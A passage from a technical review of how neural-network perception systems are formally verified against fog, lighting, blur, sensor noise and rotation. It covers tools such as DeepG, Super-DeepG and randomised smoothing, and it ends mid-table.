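The most direct source of a bound is a physical limit in the ODD, such as the 200 metres of visibility. The word "fog" alone sets only a lower limit on fog density. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses the official definition, in which fog begins when visibility drops below 1 kilometre. This makes β at least 0.003 per metre but doesn't limit how thick the fog may get. Adjectives don't reliably supply the upper limit, because their definitions vary. *SynFog* follows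 a Chinese national standard and classes a visibility of 600 metres as heavy fog, while in the construction-site dataset "heavy" means 300 to 500 metres and 600 metres would count as moderate.

An engineering drawing can give the range of the camera's position and angle. Suppose a mount holds the camera to within one degree. For a camera like the one in Ghalan and colleagues' study, with 640 pixels across a 90-degree view, one degree of tilt moves the centre of the picture by 5.6 pixels. Durand and colleagues derive the corresponding image change for all six ways a camera can shift or turn. But the mounting tolerance applies to the camera as the factory fitted it, and a mount that has slipped after a knock may be well outside it.

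Measured data can supply a range when no document does. Feng and Zhou compared the dark and well-lit images in their road recordings and found that the median dark image was 6.7 stops darker than the median well-lit one, a factor of about 100. Many of the dark images were darker still. To cover nearly all nights, an analyst would need a value from the darkest end of the distribution, where recordings are fewest. The figure is also specific to one camera with a fixed aperture and the roads it recorded.

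Another approach sets the bound by how much change a person can cope with. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) require a vision system to be unaffected by image changes that do not affect human decisions. To find the limit of such changes, they ran experiments with about 2,000 people recruited online. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car.

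The researchers used eight transformations, each linked to an entry in the CV-HAZOP checklist: changes in brightness, contrast and colour balance, random colour variation, defocus blur, frost, sensor-like noise and JPEG compression. For each transformation, they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image. For ImageNet photographs, this came to 80,000 answers.

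Frost and blur have no parameters in common, and the same increase in brightness may improve a dark photograph but degrade a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured every alteration on one scale, which they call visual change. They defined it as 1 minus a standard automatic score of how much visual information survives in the altered image. Changes that are invisible or improve the image count as 0.

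They then looked for the visual change at which human performance drops measurably. For frost on ImageNet photographs, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those for the clear image up to 0.91. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, both limits were 0.61. The ranges depend on the kind of image, so an analyst cannot transfer them to a new camera without repeating the experiment. The limits seem stable within ImageNet, since random subsets of the data gave similar curves.

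None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues checked met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this overstates how badly they did. The standard network ResNet50 classified 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of the noisy ones correctly. Because results varied between test batches, it could have passed only by scoring a full percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which was impossible with clean accuracy at 99.53%. The size of the accuracy drops is more informative than whether a network passed. On ImageNet, most drops were below half a percentage point, but one CIFAR-10 network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated.

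These were tests on random samples, so they give no proof about the images that were not sampled. To turn the requirements into verification queries, an analyst would have to find, for each reference image, the parameter values that keep visual change below 0.84, because visual change is measured on the finished image. For brightness, those values may not form a single range. The requirements also concern average accuracy rather than the result on each image.

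A human limit also differs from an ODD limit because it indicates what a network ought to manage, and the weather within the ODD can be worse than that. If the ODD includes fog too thick for human drivers to handle, the analyst still needs an image set for that fog, with a required output such as slowing down.

### When the verifier sets the range

In much of the research, none of these sources determines the range. Ghalan and colleagues describe the pixel ball as a set "whose radius is chosen for tractability", and the range of a semantic parameter can be chosen the same way. If the verifier runs out of time, the analyst shrinks the range until the proof succeeds.

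Suppose the verifier can handle haze fractions up to 0.2. In physical units, this limit corresponds to a visibility of about 880 metres for an object 50 metres away, which is thin fog, and 1,750 metres for an object 100 metres away, which isn't fog by the official definition. The proof would be correct, but calling it a proof of robustness to fog would be wrong. Similarly, the MetaRoom benchmark's camera rotation range of 0.00025 degrees would have to be 4,000 times larger to cover a mounting tolerance of one degree.

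The analyst also cannot assume that a failure will show up at either end of the range. Ghalan and colleagues blended each clear image with a simulated image of the full condition and let the strength vary from 0 to 1. For a network trained only in clear weather, the average steering error under low sun was 0.37 times the permitted amount at full strength but peaked at 1.87 times the permitted amount at a strength of 0.60. Verification limited to strengths below 0.5 would have missed this peak, as would a test at full strength.

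The range should be set from the operating condition before the verifier runs, and kept if the proof fails. Splitting the range into pieces makes this practical, because the verifier can report which pieces it has proved. A safety engineer can use a result such as "proved for visibility above 900 metres, undecided from 900 down to 200" to decide where to test.

### Letting a language model write the query

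Part of this translation can be automated. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, built a pipeline that accepts a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A large language model extracts the object, here the beak, and picks one of nine actions: remove, add noise, raise or lower brightness, raise or lower contrast, rotate, enlarge or shrink. A second model, Grounding DINO, finds the object in the image and draws a box around it. After the user approves the box, a program writes a query that restricts the change to the pixels inside it, and an ordinary verifier checks the query.

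On photographs of birds and a table of credit applicants, the language models identified the object or attribute in 85 to 98% of cases and the action in 95 to 100%. Locating the object in the photograph was much harder, and the best single setting did so correctly 55% of the time. At least one setting was right in 83% of cases, but achieving that rate would require someone to pick the right one each time. The approval step is therefore essential, because a wrong box yields a valid proof about the wrong part of the image.

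In terms of the six decisions, the pipeline automates choosing a pixel effect, though only from its list, and writing the query. It also locates the affected object, which the fog example did not need. The language model's instructions do not require a physical quantity or a range, so "noisier" enters the pipeline without an amount. In the image examples, the classification must always stay the same, and each request has only one action, so there is no order to choose.

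Fog is not among the nine actions. In one example from the instructions, the network should recognise a pedestrian "even if the cars are not clear", and the prescribed action is to add noise. A user who asks about cars in fog may well get the same action. The verifier would then check random changes to individual pixels inside a box around each car. These changes include no airlight and do not depend on distance.

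## How are changes of light, haze, blur and sensor noise verified?

Changes of light, haze, blur and noise, which researchers call photometric, alter pixel values but don't move objects in the image. For most of them, the formula g can be written as only one or two extra layers in front of the network. How much the verifier can then prove depends largely on whether g is linear in its parameter.

### Brightness and uniform haze

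A brightness change turns each pixel value x into x + b. The uniform haze formula from the previous section, (1 − h)x + hA, equals x + h(A − x). Because the reference image is fixed, each formula is a constant plus the parameter (b or h) times another constant, so an ordinary network layer can compute it.

Take the two-pixel network used earlier, with reference values x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3 and output y = x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − 0.5). With an airlight of 0.8, the added layers are:

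brightness: x₁ = 0.5 + b, x₂ = 0.3 + b

haze: x₁ = 0.5 + 0.3h, x₂ = 0.3 + 0.5h

In haze, the ReLU receives 0.3h, which is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and y = 0.3 + 0.5h − 0.3h = 0.3 + 0.2h. The output stays above 0 for every h from 0 to 1. The added layer is linear, so it adds no error to the bounds.

Haze followed by a brightness change is jointly linear in h and b. If the brightness changes first, the formula contains the product of h and b, which is not linear. A range for the airlight A causes the same problem, because A appears only in the product hA. One solution is to replace hA with a new unknown u, so that the pixel becomes (1 − h)x + u, with u between h times the darkest airlight and h times the brightest. These limits are linear, but they relate two unknowns, u and h, and the VNN-LIB query format could not express such constraints until this year. Ladner and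 colleagues report that version 2.0 removes this restriction and also accepts nonlinear operations. Fog that depends on distance needs nonlinear operations because exp(−βd) is nonlinear in β.

Adding b models stronger light poorly because it brightens black and white surfaces equally, as stray light inside the lens does. Doubling the light doubles what every pixel receives, so black surfaces stay black and white ones gain most. Multiplying every pixel by 1 + c is closer to a change of illumination or exposure, and it is also linear in its parameter. The change is still a multiplication after the camera applies its tone curve if that curve is close to a power law. Modelling reddish evening light requires a separate factor for each colour channel, so there are three parameters instead of one.

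### Contrast and clipping

Studies define "contrast" differently. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) scale pixel values around a fixed mean μ, replacing x with μ + c(x − μ). This is linear in c when the image is fixed. They could combine brightness with random pixel noise in one query, but not contrast with noise, because noise makes x unknown as well, and c(x − μ) would then be a product of two unknowns.

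*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) models a contrast change as (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1. This formula is not linear in ε, because ε is in the denominator, and the paper tests contrast only on sampled values. However, the formula can be rewritten as 0.5 + s(x − 0.5), where s = 1/(1 − ε), and this is linear in s. Varying s from 1 to 2 gives the same images as varying ε from 0 to 0.5. Whether a change is linear can therefore depend on the choice of parameter.

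The cut-off remains. A camera cannot store values below 0 or above 1, and Mohapatra and colleagues express this limit as

clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

For v = 1.2, this gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. Clipping adds two ReLUs per pixel value, or 6,144 for a 32 by 32 colour image, but most of them don't make verification harder. A pixel at 0.5 that brightens or darkens by at most 0.2 never reaches 0 or 1, so both of its ReLUs behave linearly. A pixel at 0.9 saturates once b exceeds 0.1, and the verifier has to bound the resulting kink with straight lines or split the range of b there.

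The brightness formula of Elboher and colleagues does not clip pixel values, although they let b go up to 0.5. A pixel at 0.7 would then reach 1.2, above the maximum of 1. The set therefore contains the wrong images when b is large, since a camera would have recorded all the brightest areas as uniform white. The haze formula cannot leave the valid range, because it takes a weighted average of two values between 0 and 1.

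### Hue, saturation and lightness

Mohapatra and colleagues based the colour layers in their tool, Semantify-NN, on hue, saturation and lightness (HSL). Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which they number from 0 to 6, with red at 0, yellow at 1 and green at 2. Saturation measures how far the colour is from grey, and lightness runs from black to white.

A shift in hue changes each of the three channels according to

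channel = m + d·φ(hue + shift),

where m and d are constants that depend on the pixel's saturation and lightness. The function φ consists of straight pieces. For the red channel it is 1 up to hue 1, falls to 0 at hue 2, stays there until hue 4, and climbs back to 1 at hue 5. Four ReLUs reproduce it exactly:

φ(t) = 1 − ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 4) − ReLU(t − 5).

For example, a red pixel with channel values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) becomes orange (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) after a shift of 0.5 and yellow (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) after a shift of 1. The layers for saturation and lightness are also piecewise linear.

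These layers are exact, but a verifier still loses precision at their kinks. Splitting the range greatly improved the hue results in the earlier table. No single split removes every kink, however, because pixels that start at different hues reach their kinks at different shifts.

An analyst should check such a layer on a few pixels before trusting any proof. Mohapatra and colleagues print a ReLU version of the lightness factor that gives 1 for a black pixel, but their definition gives 0. This may be only a misprint, but if the code had the same error, the proof would be valid only for images other than the intended ones.

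Hue shifts may not correspond to any operating condition, because coloured light doesn't rotate every colour around the wheel by the same angle. For a traffic-sign network, the average certified hue shift was 2.310, enough to turn a red sign green. Adding colour-shifted images to the training data raised this only to 2.407, and raised the certified lightness change from 0.332 to 0.362. The lightness result is more relevant to safety, though an additive change in lightness only approximates a change in the light.

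### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a grid of weights called a kernel. For a camera that shakes along a 45-degree diagonal, a 3 by 3 kernel gives weights of one third each to the pixel, its upper-right neighbour and its lower-left neighbour.

Brückner and Lomuscio start from the identity kernel, which leaves the image unchanged, and blend it in a straight line into the target kernel as a strength z runs from 0 to 1. In the diagonal example, the centre has weight 1 − 2z/3 and each of the two neighbours z/3. Since averaging is linear, each pixel follows the formula

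x + z(x̄ − x),

where x̄ is its fully blurred value. This is the haze formula with x̄ in place of the airlight. A pixel at 0.9 whose two neighbours are at 0.3 becomes 0.9 − 0.4z. A program therefore blurs the image once in advance and puts the results into one linear layer with a single input.

They compared this with a 2022 method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which lets each pixel take any value between the lowest and highest in its neighbourhood. That covers every kernel with weights from 0 to 1, but it also lets neighbouring pixels vary independently. This baseline yielded no proofs. On all four groups of networks, even with 3 by 3 kernels, the verifier found a counterexample in the enlarged set for nearly every image.

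The new method worked even on ResNet18, a CIFAR-10 network with 11.7 million parameters. The table shows the number of images, out of 50 correctly classified ones, for which the verifier proved that the network's answer stays the same for all z from 0 to 1.

| Kernel width | Box blur | Sharpening | Shake at 0° | Shake at 45° | Shake at 90° | Shake at 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 |
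| 5 pixels | 22 | 43 | 30 | 26 | 34 | 23 |
| 7 pixels | 14 | 40 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| 9 pixels | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

No query timed out. For every image it did not prove robust, the verifier found a blurred version that the network misclassified, so the numbers fall because of the network's errors, not the limits of the proof method. Queries took between 75 seconds and 5 minutes per image on average. The wide kernels are severe for such small images, since 9 pixels is more than a quarter of the width.

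However, a partial blend doesn't reproduce a shorter movement. Halfway to a 9-pixel streak, the formula produces a sharp picture with a faint 9-pixel smear over it, whereas a camera that moved half as far would record a shorter streak with no sharp picture underneath. A proof over the whole range of z for the 9-pixel kernel therefore doesn't cover a 5-pixel streak.

The same construction can close this gap for horizontal and vertical shake. If each pixel is treated as a uniform block, a streak 4 pixels long has weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, which is exactly three eighths of the 3-pixel kernel plus five eighths of the 5-pixel kernel. An analyst can cover every length up to 9 pixels with four queries by blending from each kernel to the next longer one, instead of always starting from the identity.

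DeepCert uses Gaussian blur, whose weights follow a bell curve that widens as ε grows. The weights aren't linear in ε, and Paterson and colleagues also tested robustness to this blur rather than formally verifying it.

*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) applies blur to an image before it passes through three networks. The first compresses the image for radio transmission, the second reconstructs it, and the third classifies the result. In the worked example, a single query over the joined networks covers a traffic light image with blur strength from 0 to 1, noise from an attacker and ordinary radio noise. The paper reports proofs of the required output for 263 of 600 queries. The attacker's noise also affects that share, so it doesn't measure robustness to blur alone.

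### DeepCert and the ranking of networks

DeepCert was an early attempt to use such sets to choose between networks. Paterson and colleagues trained six classifiers on seven types of German speed-limit sign. For each image and network, they searched for the smallest amount of haze that caused an error, repeatedly halving the search interval until it was narrow enough.

They ran formal verification only for haze, using the two smallest networks (1A and 1B) and 30 images of one sign type. They also found the smallest pixel ball that contained an error. The table gives results for four of the six images they list.

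| Image | Pixel ball, 1A | Pixel ball, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On image 4, network 1B is more robust as measured by the pixel ball, but 1A withstands more haze. Image 52 shows the same pattern, although the paper's text states the opposite of its table. On image 114, the pixel ball does not distinguish the networks, but 1A withstands twice as much haze.

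These images show that the two rankings can disagree, but not how often they do, because Paterson and colleagues selected them. The pixel-ball differences are also small. If the formal search stopped at an interval of 0.002, as the tests did, 0.002 and 0.006 are only two steps apart.

Uniform haze is more defensible here than for a street scene, because a cropped traffic sign is nearly all at one distance. In the fog from the earlier example, with a visibility of 200 metres, a haze fraction of 0.623 corresponds to a sign about 50 metres away and 0.525 to one about 38 metres away. By this measure, network 1A would still classify the sign in image 4 correctly from 12 metres farther away. The conversion assumes that the haze colour and tone curve match the real camera.

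For all 30 images in this small sample, formal verification gave the same limit as testing, so testing had missed no failures at lower haze levels. The proof still adds certainty about the untested levels.

The full tests also showed a weakness in the usual requirement that the network's answer must not change. Accuracy for one of the seven sign types barely fell even in the thickest haze, and two of the networks assigned a blank image of the haze colour to that type. A verifier could prove these networks robust to any amount of haze on such a sign, even though at full haze they would be reporting a speed limit from a blank image.

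### Runway images in changing light

A landing system often outputs a position rather than a class. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) verified a network that draws a box around the runway. Their method is called IBP IoU or VerifIoU. IoU (intersection over union) is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and they required at least 0.5.

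A bound-propagation tool first computes limits for the four numbers that define the predicted box. The second step finds the smallest overlap with the true box within those limits. Direct interval arithmetic treats the shared area and the total area as independent, so its lower bound on the overlap is needlessly low. Cohen and colleagues use the fact that overlap falls whenever one side of the predicted box moves away from its true position, wherever the other sides are. The worst box must therefore have every side at one of its two limits, so checking those combinations gives the exact minimum.

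They tested this on 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, taken 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. At a brightness change of 0.006, the exact second step raised the share of certified boxes from 38.9% to 86.1%. The results with the exact step were:

| Change | Range tried | Certified boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 to 0.02 | 94.4% at 0.004, 66.7% at 0.008 |
| Contrast | 0 to 0.1 | 82.5% at 0.01, 38.1% at 0.03 |
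| Pixel ball | 0 to 0.002 | 97.2% at 0.0004, 27.8% at 0.0008 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 0.0039, so a brightness change of 0.008 is about two grey levels. The pixel balls are far smaller than one grey level, so if the network receives 8-bit values, the reference image is the only image in such a ball that a camera could store.

These ranges are very small compared with the variation in daylight. Cohen and colleagues use "contrast" to mean multiplying every pixel by a constant, which is the better model of a change in exposure. The constant appears to be 1 plus the listed value, since their ranges make sense on that reading. Assuming a typical tone curve with an exponent of 2.2, the largest factor they tried, 1.1, means 23% more light, or about a third of a stop. The factor of 1.03, at which they certified 38.1% of boxes, means 7% more light. Full summer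 sun gives roughly 100,000 lux, fifty times the level at which the "day" category begins in PAS 1883.

The camera's exposure control removes most of that variation before the network receives the image. The relevant range therefore covers the error left after the control has reacted and the larger error while it is still adjusting. Cohen and colleagues describe their changes as plausible to experts, but they don't derive the limits from a camera or from measured light. A single factor also can't represent a cloud's shadow across half the runway.

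A box may go uncertified only because the bounds are loose. The method found the worst instability in images taken far from the runway, where even a brightness change of 0.002 gave a guaranteed overlap of only 0.34. Part of that instability comes from the overlap requirement, which penalizes small boxes more than large ones for the same shift. The smallest runway covers 70 pixels. If a box of 10 by 7 pixels shifts by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, its overlap drops to 0.40, whereas a box with ten times the area would stay well above 0.5.

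Elboher and colleagues could use much larger ranges, with brightness changes up to 0.5 and contrast stretched or compressed by up to 90%. They worked with Airbus on a classifier that distinguishes aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes during taxiing. The classifier takes grey images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and the verifier had more than 6 hours for each query. They also skipped about 60% of the queries, because a proof for a wide range covers every narrower range within it, and a failure found in a narrow range is also a failure in every wider range that contains it.

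They found that the classifier was much more sensitive to pixel noise than to brightness or contrast, and called this reassuring because outdoor light is so hard to predict. The direction of that result was inevitable, because a pixel ball of radius 0.1 contains every brightness change of up to 0.1. No network can be more robust to the ball than to the brightness change, so only the size of the difference is informative about this network.

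### From the runway box to the aircraft's position

After finding the runway, a system has to locate points such as the runway's corners to work out the aircraft's position and orientation. In a project with Boeing, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) applied verification to the networks that locate these points, in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*. According to Cohen and colleagues, this work certified brightness changes of 0.00005 for all images, 0.0005 for 90% and 0.05 for 80%.

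They then combined the two stages by taking the smaller of the two limits at each level, a method they called naive. It gives 0.0005 as the brightness change at which 90% of cases are safe. But if each stage fails on a different 10% of cases, only 80% are safe in both. A change in light can also move the box that the first network produces, which changes the crop that the second network receives. A proof about one fixed crop doesn't cover the shifted ones. The analyst has to verify the second stage for every crop that the first can produce, or treat both networks and the cropping as one system, as Le and colleagues did for their simpler chain.

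*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) extends this line of work to the general problem of finding an object's position and rotation from an image.

### Why a ball cuts off sensor noise

Sensor noise gives every pixel its own random error, so no single strength parameter determines the image. Elboher and colleagues use a pixel ball to represent noise from several sources, including heat in the sensor and low light. A pixel ball is a poor fit for real noise for two reasons.

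Noise depends on the signal. Suppose a pixel saturates at N electrons, reading it out adds noise of r electrons, and the camera applies gain G. On the scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of a pixel with average value x is then

σ(x) = (G/N)·√(xN/G + r²).

For the sensor in the earlier exposure example (N = 10,000, r = 5) at a gain of 16, σ ranges from 0.012 for a dark pixel at 0.05 to 0.039 for a bright one at 0.9. A ball with a single radius is therefore too large for dark pixels or too small for bright ones. The analyst can instead give each pixel its own limits, which any verifier accepts.

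A harder problem is that the noise has no practical upper limit. If the limits are set at three standard deviations, a single pixel value stays within them 99.7% of the time. But an image has 3,072 values, and if their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, only about one noisy image in 4,000 lies entirely inside the box. To contain 99% of the images, the limits must be about 4.65 standard deviations. For a half-bright pixel, this is 8/255 in good light and 35/255 with four stops less light. At radius 8/255, the competition network described earlier was certified on only about a third of test images.

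Even a box that is large enough is a poor model of sensor noise, because it includes images in which every error pushes the network's output in the same harmful direction. Independent random errors will almost never do that. A counterexample from the box may therefore be an image that the sensor would not produce in years of use.

For noise, a bound on the probability of error is more useful. An analyst can draw noisy versions of an image from the σ(x) formula and count the errors. If the network classifies all of 1,000 versions correctly, its error rate on that image is below 0.69%, with 99.9% confidence. At 30 images per second, a rate just below that bound would still mean an error about every 5 seconds. Showing that the rate is below one in a million with the same confidence takes 6.9 million draws without an error.

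### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on random draws, but it produces a guarantee for every change within a range. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which creates many randomly altered copies of each image, runs the original network on all of them, and returns the most common answer.

In its basic form, the alteration adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel. If the original network gives the same answer with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then the smoothed answer cannot change for any image within a distance of

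R = s·Φ⁻¹(p).

The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. The rule covers any change of that size, including one that an attacker designs.

The distance between a real noisy image and the clean one is fairly predictable, so this ball fits real noise better than a limit per pixel does. If all 3,072 values are at half brightness, the distance is about 0.39 in good light and 1.6 with four stops less light. With s = 0.25 and 10,000 copies that all receive the same answer, R is 0.80. The guarantee then covers the noise in good light, except in extremely rare cases, but not the noise in poor light. A network usually needs special training to classify copies altered this heavily.

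The analyst can apply the same idea to the parameter of a semantic change. For brightness, the analyst draws a random amount for each copy from a normal distribution with standard deviation s and adds it to every pixel. If the light changes by b, the total change in brightness follows the same distribution shifted by b. Because the two distributions overlap, an answer with probability p under the first has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |b|/s) under the second. This bound is above one half as long as |b| is less than s·Φ⁻¹(p). With s = 0.1, if all 1,000 copies give the same answer, that answer is guaranteed for changes of up to 0.25 with 99.9% confidence. With 10,000 agreeing copies, the limit rises to 0.32 at the same confidence.

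This argument requires that two changes in a row equal one larger change of the same kind. Brightness satisfies this until pixels clip at 0 or 1, after which subtracting b no longer restores the original. Haze satisfies it in optical thickness, the product βd, provided the airlight is known and fixed, because two layers of fog act like one layer with their combined thickness. Since thickness cannot be negative, exponential random amounts suit it better than Gaussian ones. If their mean is m, the guarantee extends to a thickness of m·ln(1/(2(1 − p))). For m = 0.25 and 1,000 unanimous copies, this thickness is 1.07, which corresponds to a haze fraction of 0.66. That covers a sign 50 metres away when visibility is 200 metres.

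Shake kernels don't combine in this way. Applying a uniform streak twice gives a kernel that peaks in the middle, not a longer uniform streak. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) cites GSmooth, which generalises smoothing to a wider class of semantic transformations. Other researchers have applied smoothing to camera movement.

The 99.9% is the chance that the random copies did not give a misleading estimate of p. It does not measure the share of foggy days or real images on which the system works. Within the certified range, the guarantee covers every value of the parameter, but only for images that the formula produces from one reference image. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not cover a vehicle that runs the original network once per image. Using the smoothed classifier means running the network on 1,000 copies of every image,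 which may be too slow for a moving car.

Some recent verifiers instead give probabilistic results for the original network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 entries NNV and n2v include methods based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled outputs to compute limits that a new random sample will fall within with a stated probability. The NNV team reports that this approach scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's exact methods. Unlike bound propagation, it allows a small share of images in the set to violate the limits, and that share depends on how the analyst draws the samples.

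## How are rotation, shift and camera movement verified?

Rotation, shift and camera movement are geometric changes. Unlike changes of light or haze, they move scene points within the image, which makes the formula g much harder to bound. To rotate an image by an angle θ, a program works out where each pixel of the new image came from in the reference image. This position usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates the new pixel's value by taking a weighted average of the four surrounding reference pixels, with more weight on the nearer ones.

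As θ changes, the reading position moves along an arc and the weights change. When the position crosses into a new group of four pixels, different pixel values enter the formula and its slope changes abruptly. The value of a rotated pixel therefore follows a curve with kinks, and each pixel has a different curve.

### One pixel in a rotating image

Take a pixel 10 pixels to the right of the image centre, in an image made of horizontal bands. The row through the centre is asphalt with a value of 0.2, the row above it is white paint at 0.8, and the next row up is worn paint at 0.5. Suppose the image rotates so that the reading position moves up, to a height of 10 sin θ pixels. The bands don't vary sideways, so only this height matters:

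value = 0.2 + 6 sin θ, for θ up to 5.74°

value = 1.1 − 3 sin θ, for θ from 5.74° to 9°.

The pixel brightens from 0.2 to 0.8 as the reading position reaches the white row, then darkens to 0.63. The simplest verifier would keep only the limits 0.2 and 0.8, and would allow any value between them at any angle, regardless of the neighbouring pixels' values.

When an image rotates, pixels farther from the centre move farther, and their values have more kinks as the angle changes. One degree of rotation moves the reading position by about a quarter of a pixel at the edge of an image 28 pixels wide, and by 5.6 pixels at the edge of a camera image 640 pixels wide.

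### DeepG's three steps

DeepG, published by Balunović, Baader and colleagues in 2019, places one straight line above each pixel's curve and another below it. Both lines depend on θ, so a verifier can cancel changes that pixels share, as it did with the light level k in the toy network. DeepG treats the whole rotation formula as one function of the angle, whereas the tool of Mohapatra and colleagues bounds each sine, product and maximum in the formula separately, which lets errors accumulate.

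*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) divides DeepG into three steps. DeepG first computes the pixel's value at a few sample angles and, among the lines that stay on or above all the samples, finds the one with the smallest average gap. In the example, the values at 0°, 3°, 6° and 9° are 0.200, 0.514, 0.786 and 0.631. The best upper line is 0.242 + 0.0908θ, with θ in degrees, and it passes through the middle two samples. This line isn't a valid bound yet, because the samples missed the pixel's peak of 0.8 at 5.74°, where the line is only at 0.763.

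The second step finds a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the gap between the line and the curve can change. The line rises by 0.0908 per degree and the curve never falls by more than 0.0524 per degree, so the gap changes by less than 0.144 per degree.

DeepG then uses this constant to raise the line until it is valid at every angle. It measures the gap at the centre of a range of angles. Elsewhere in the range, the gap can be smaller by at most 0.144 times half the range's width. If DeepG treats the 9° range as a single piece, it has to raise the line by 0.67 to be safe, which makes the bound useless. The correction drops to 0.11 with nine pieces of 1° and to 0.043 with 90 pieces. The smallest correction that would work is 0.037. DeepG keeps splitting the piece with the worst result until the remaining error is below a chosen tolerance.

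The lower line runs from about 0.2 at 0° to 0.63 at 9°. The gap between the two lines averages about 0.28 over the range, compared with 0.6 for the limits that ignore the angle. Because a straight line cannot follow a curve that rises and then falls, the upper line is still poor at 9°, where it reaches 1.10 even though no pixel can exceed 1.

### Faster intervals and better lines

DeepG is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) returned to the cruder approach of keeping only each pixel's lowest and highest values, but applied it over very small ranges of angle. The reading positions and interpolation weights depend on the angle and the image size, not on what the image shows. A graphics processor can therefore compute them once for a collection of images and skip the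 zero weights, which typically make up more than 99% of the total.

These crude limits work because Yang and colleagues also trained networks to suit them. During training, their program picks a random angle, forms a narrow range around it, and penalises the network for its worst possible output in that range. On MNIST, a set of 28-pixel-wide handwritten digits, they certified 94.2% of the 10,000 test images for rotations of up to 30° either way, taking 0.00045 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, they certified 65% of 100 images, the same share that DeepG certified on those images. Their network classified 80.5% of unrotated test images correctly, compared with 71.2% for the network in the DeepG test.

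They also verified a network that predicts a steering angle from a road image, for rotations of up to 2° either way. With ordinary training, the verifier could not narrow the predicted angle to less than the full 180° range. The certified range was 5.43° wide on average with the matching training. The network's average error was 5.36° on the original images and 8.05° at the worse end of the certified range, so most of the error was present without any rotation.

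The method depends heavily on this training. Cohen and colleagues could certify only 23% of images for the same 10° range on a CIFAR-10 network without this training, however finely they split the range. In exact arithmetic, smaller pieces should keep tightening the limits, so rounding may be part of the problem. In the finest pieces they tried, a pixel at the edge of the image moves by about half a millionth of a pixel, which is less than the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near its coordinates.

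*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) improves the lines instead. It bounds each curve from above by the lowest of several lines and from below by the highest of several. In the one-pixel example, a second upper line through the samples at 6° and 9° follows the falling part of the curve almost exactly. With two upper lines and one lower line, the gap between the upper and lower bounds averages only about 0.16, before a small correction.

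For one convolutional MNIST network, with a single set of bounds covering all rotations up to 10°, piecewise lines raised the share of certified images from 20% to 48% of the 50 tested. Splitting the range made the gain much smaller. On CIFAR-10, for combined rotation and shear, piecewise lines certified 66% of images and DeepG certified 54.2%, but single lines already reached 65% with the same verifier, which is stronger than DeepG's.

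Their results also show that a counterexample can be an artefact of loose bounds. On a small two-layer network with shear, the verifier settled all 50 images under both kinds of bounds. It reported counterexamples for 40 images with single lines and 37 with piecewise lines, and proved the rest robust. At least three images therefore changed from a counterexample to a proof. Their counterexamples cannot have been sheared versions of the reference image, and lay in the extra space that the looser lines admitted. An analyst should confirm a failure by applying the transformation itself before reporting it.

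### Super-DeepG

Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA built Super-DeepG, which keeps DeepG's single lines but finds them differently. The best line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise it could move closer to all of them. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the touching point and computes the best slope from a direct formula. These calculations are independent, so a graphics processor can do them for all pixels at once.

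For the correction, the tool cuts the range into N equal pieces from the start instead of deciding after each round which piece to split. To match a tolerance of ε, it needs

N ≥ L × (width of the range) / (2ε),

where L is the Lipschitz constant. In the one-pixel example, a tolerance of 0.0072 requires 90 pieces. Like the semantic layers of Mohapatra and colleagues, the finished bounds form a first layer in front of the network.

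The table compares the two tools on 100 test images per row. "Correct" is the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly, which is the most any verifier could certify.

| Images and change | Correct | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
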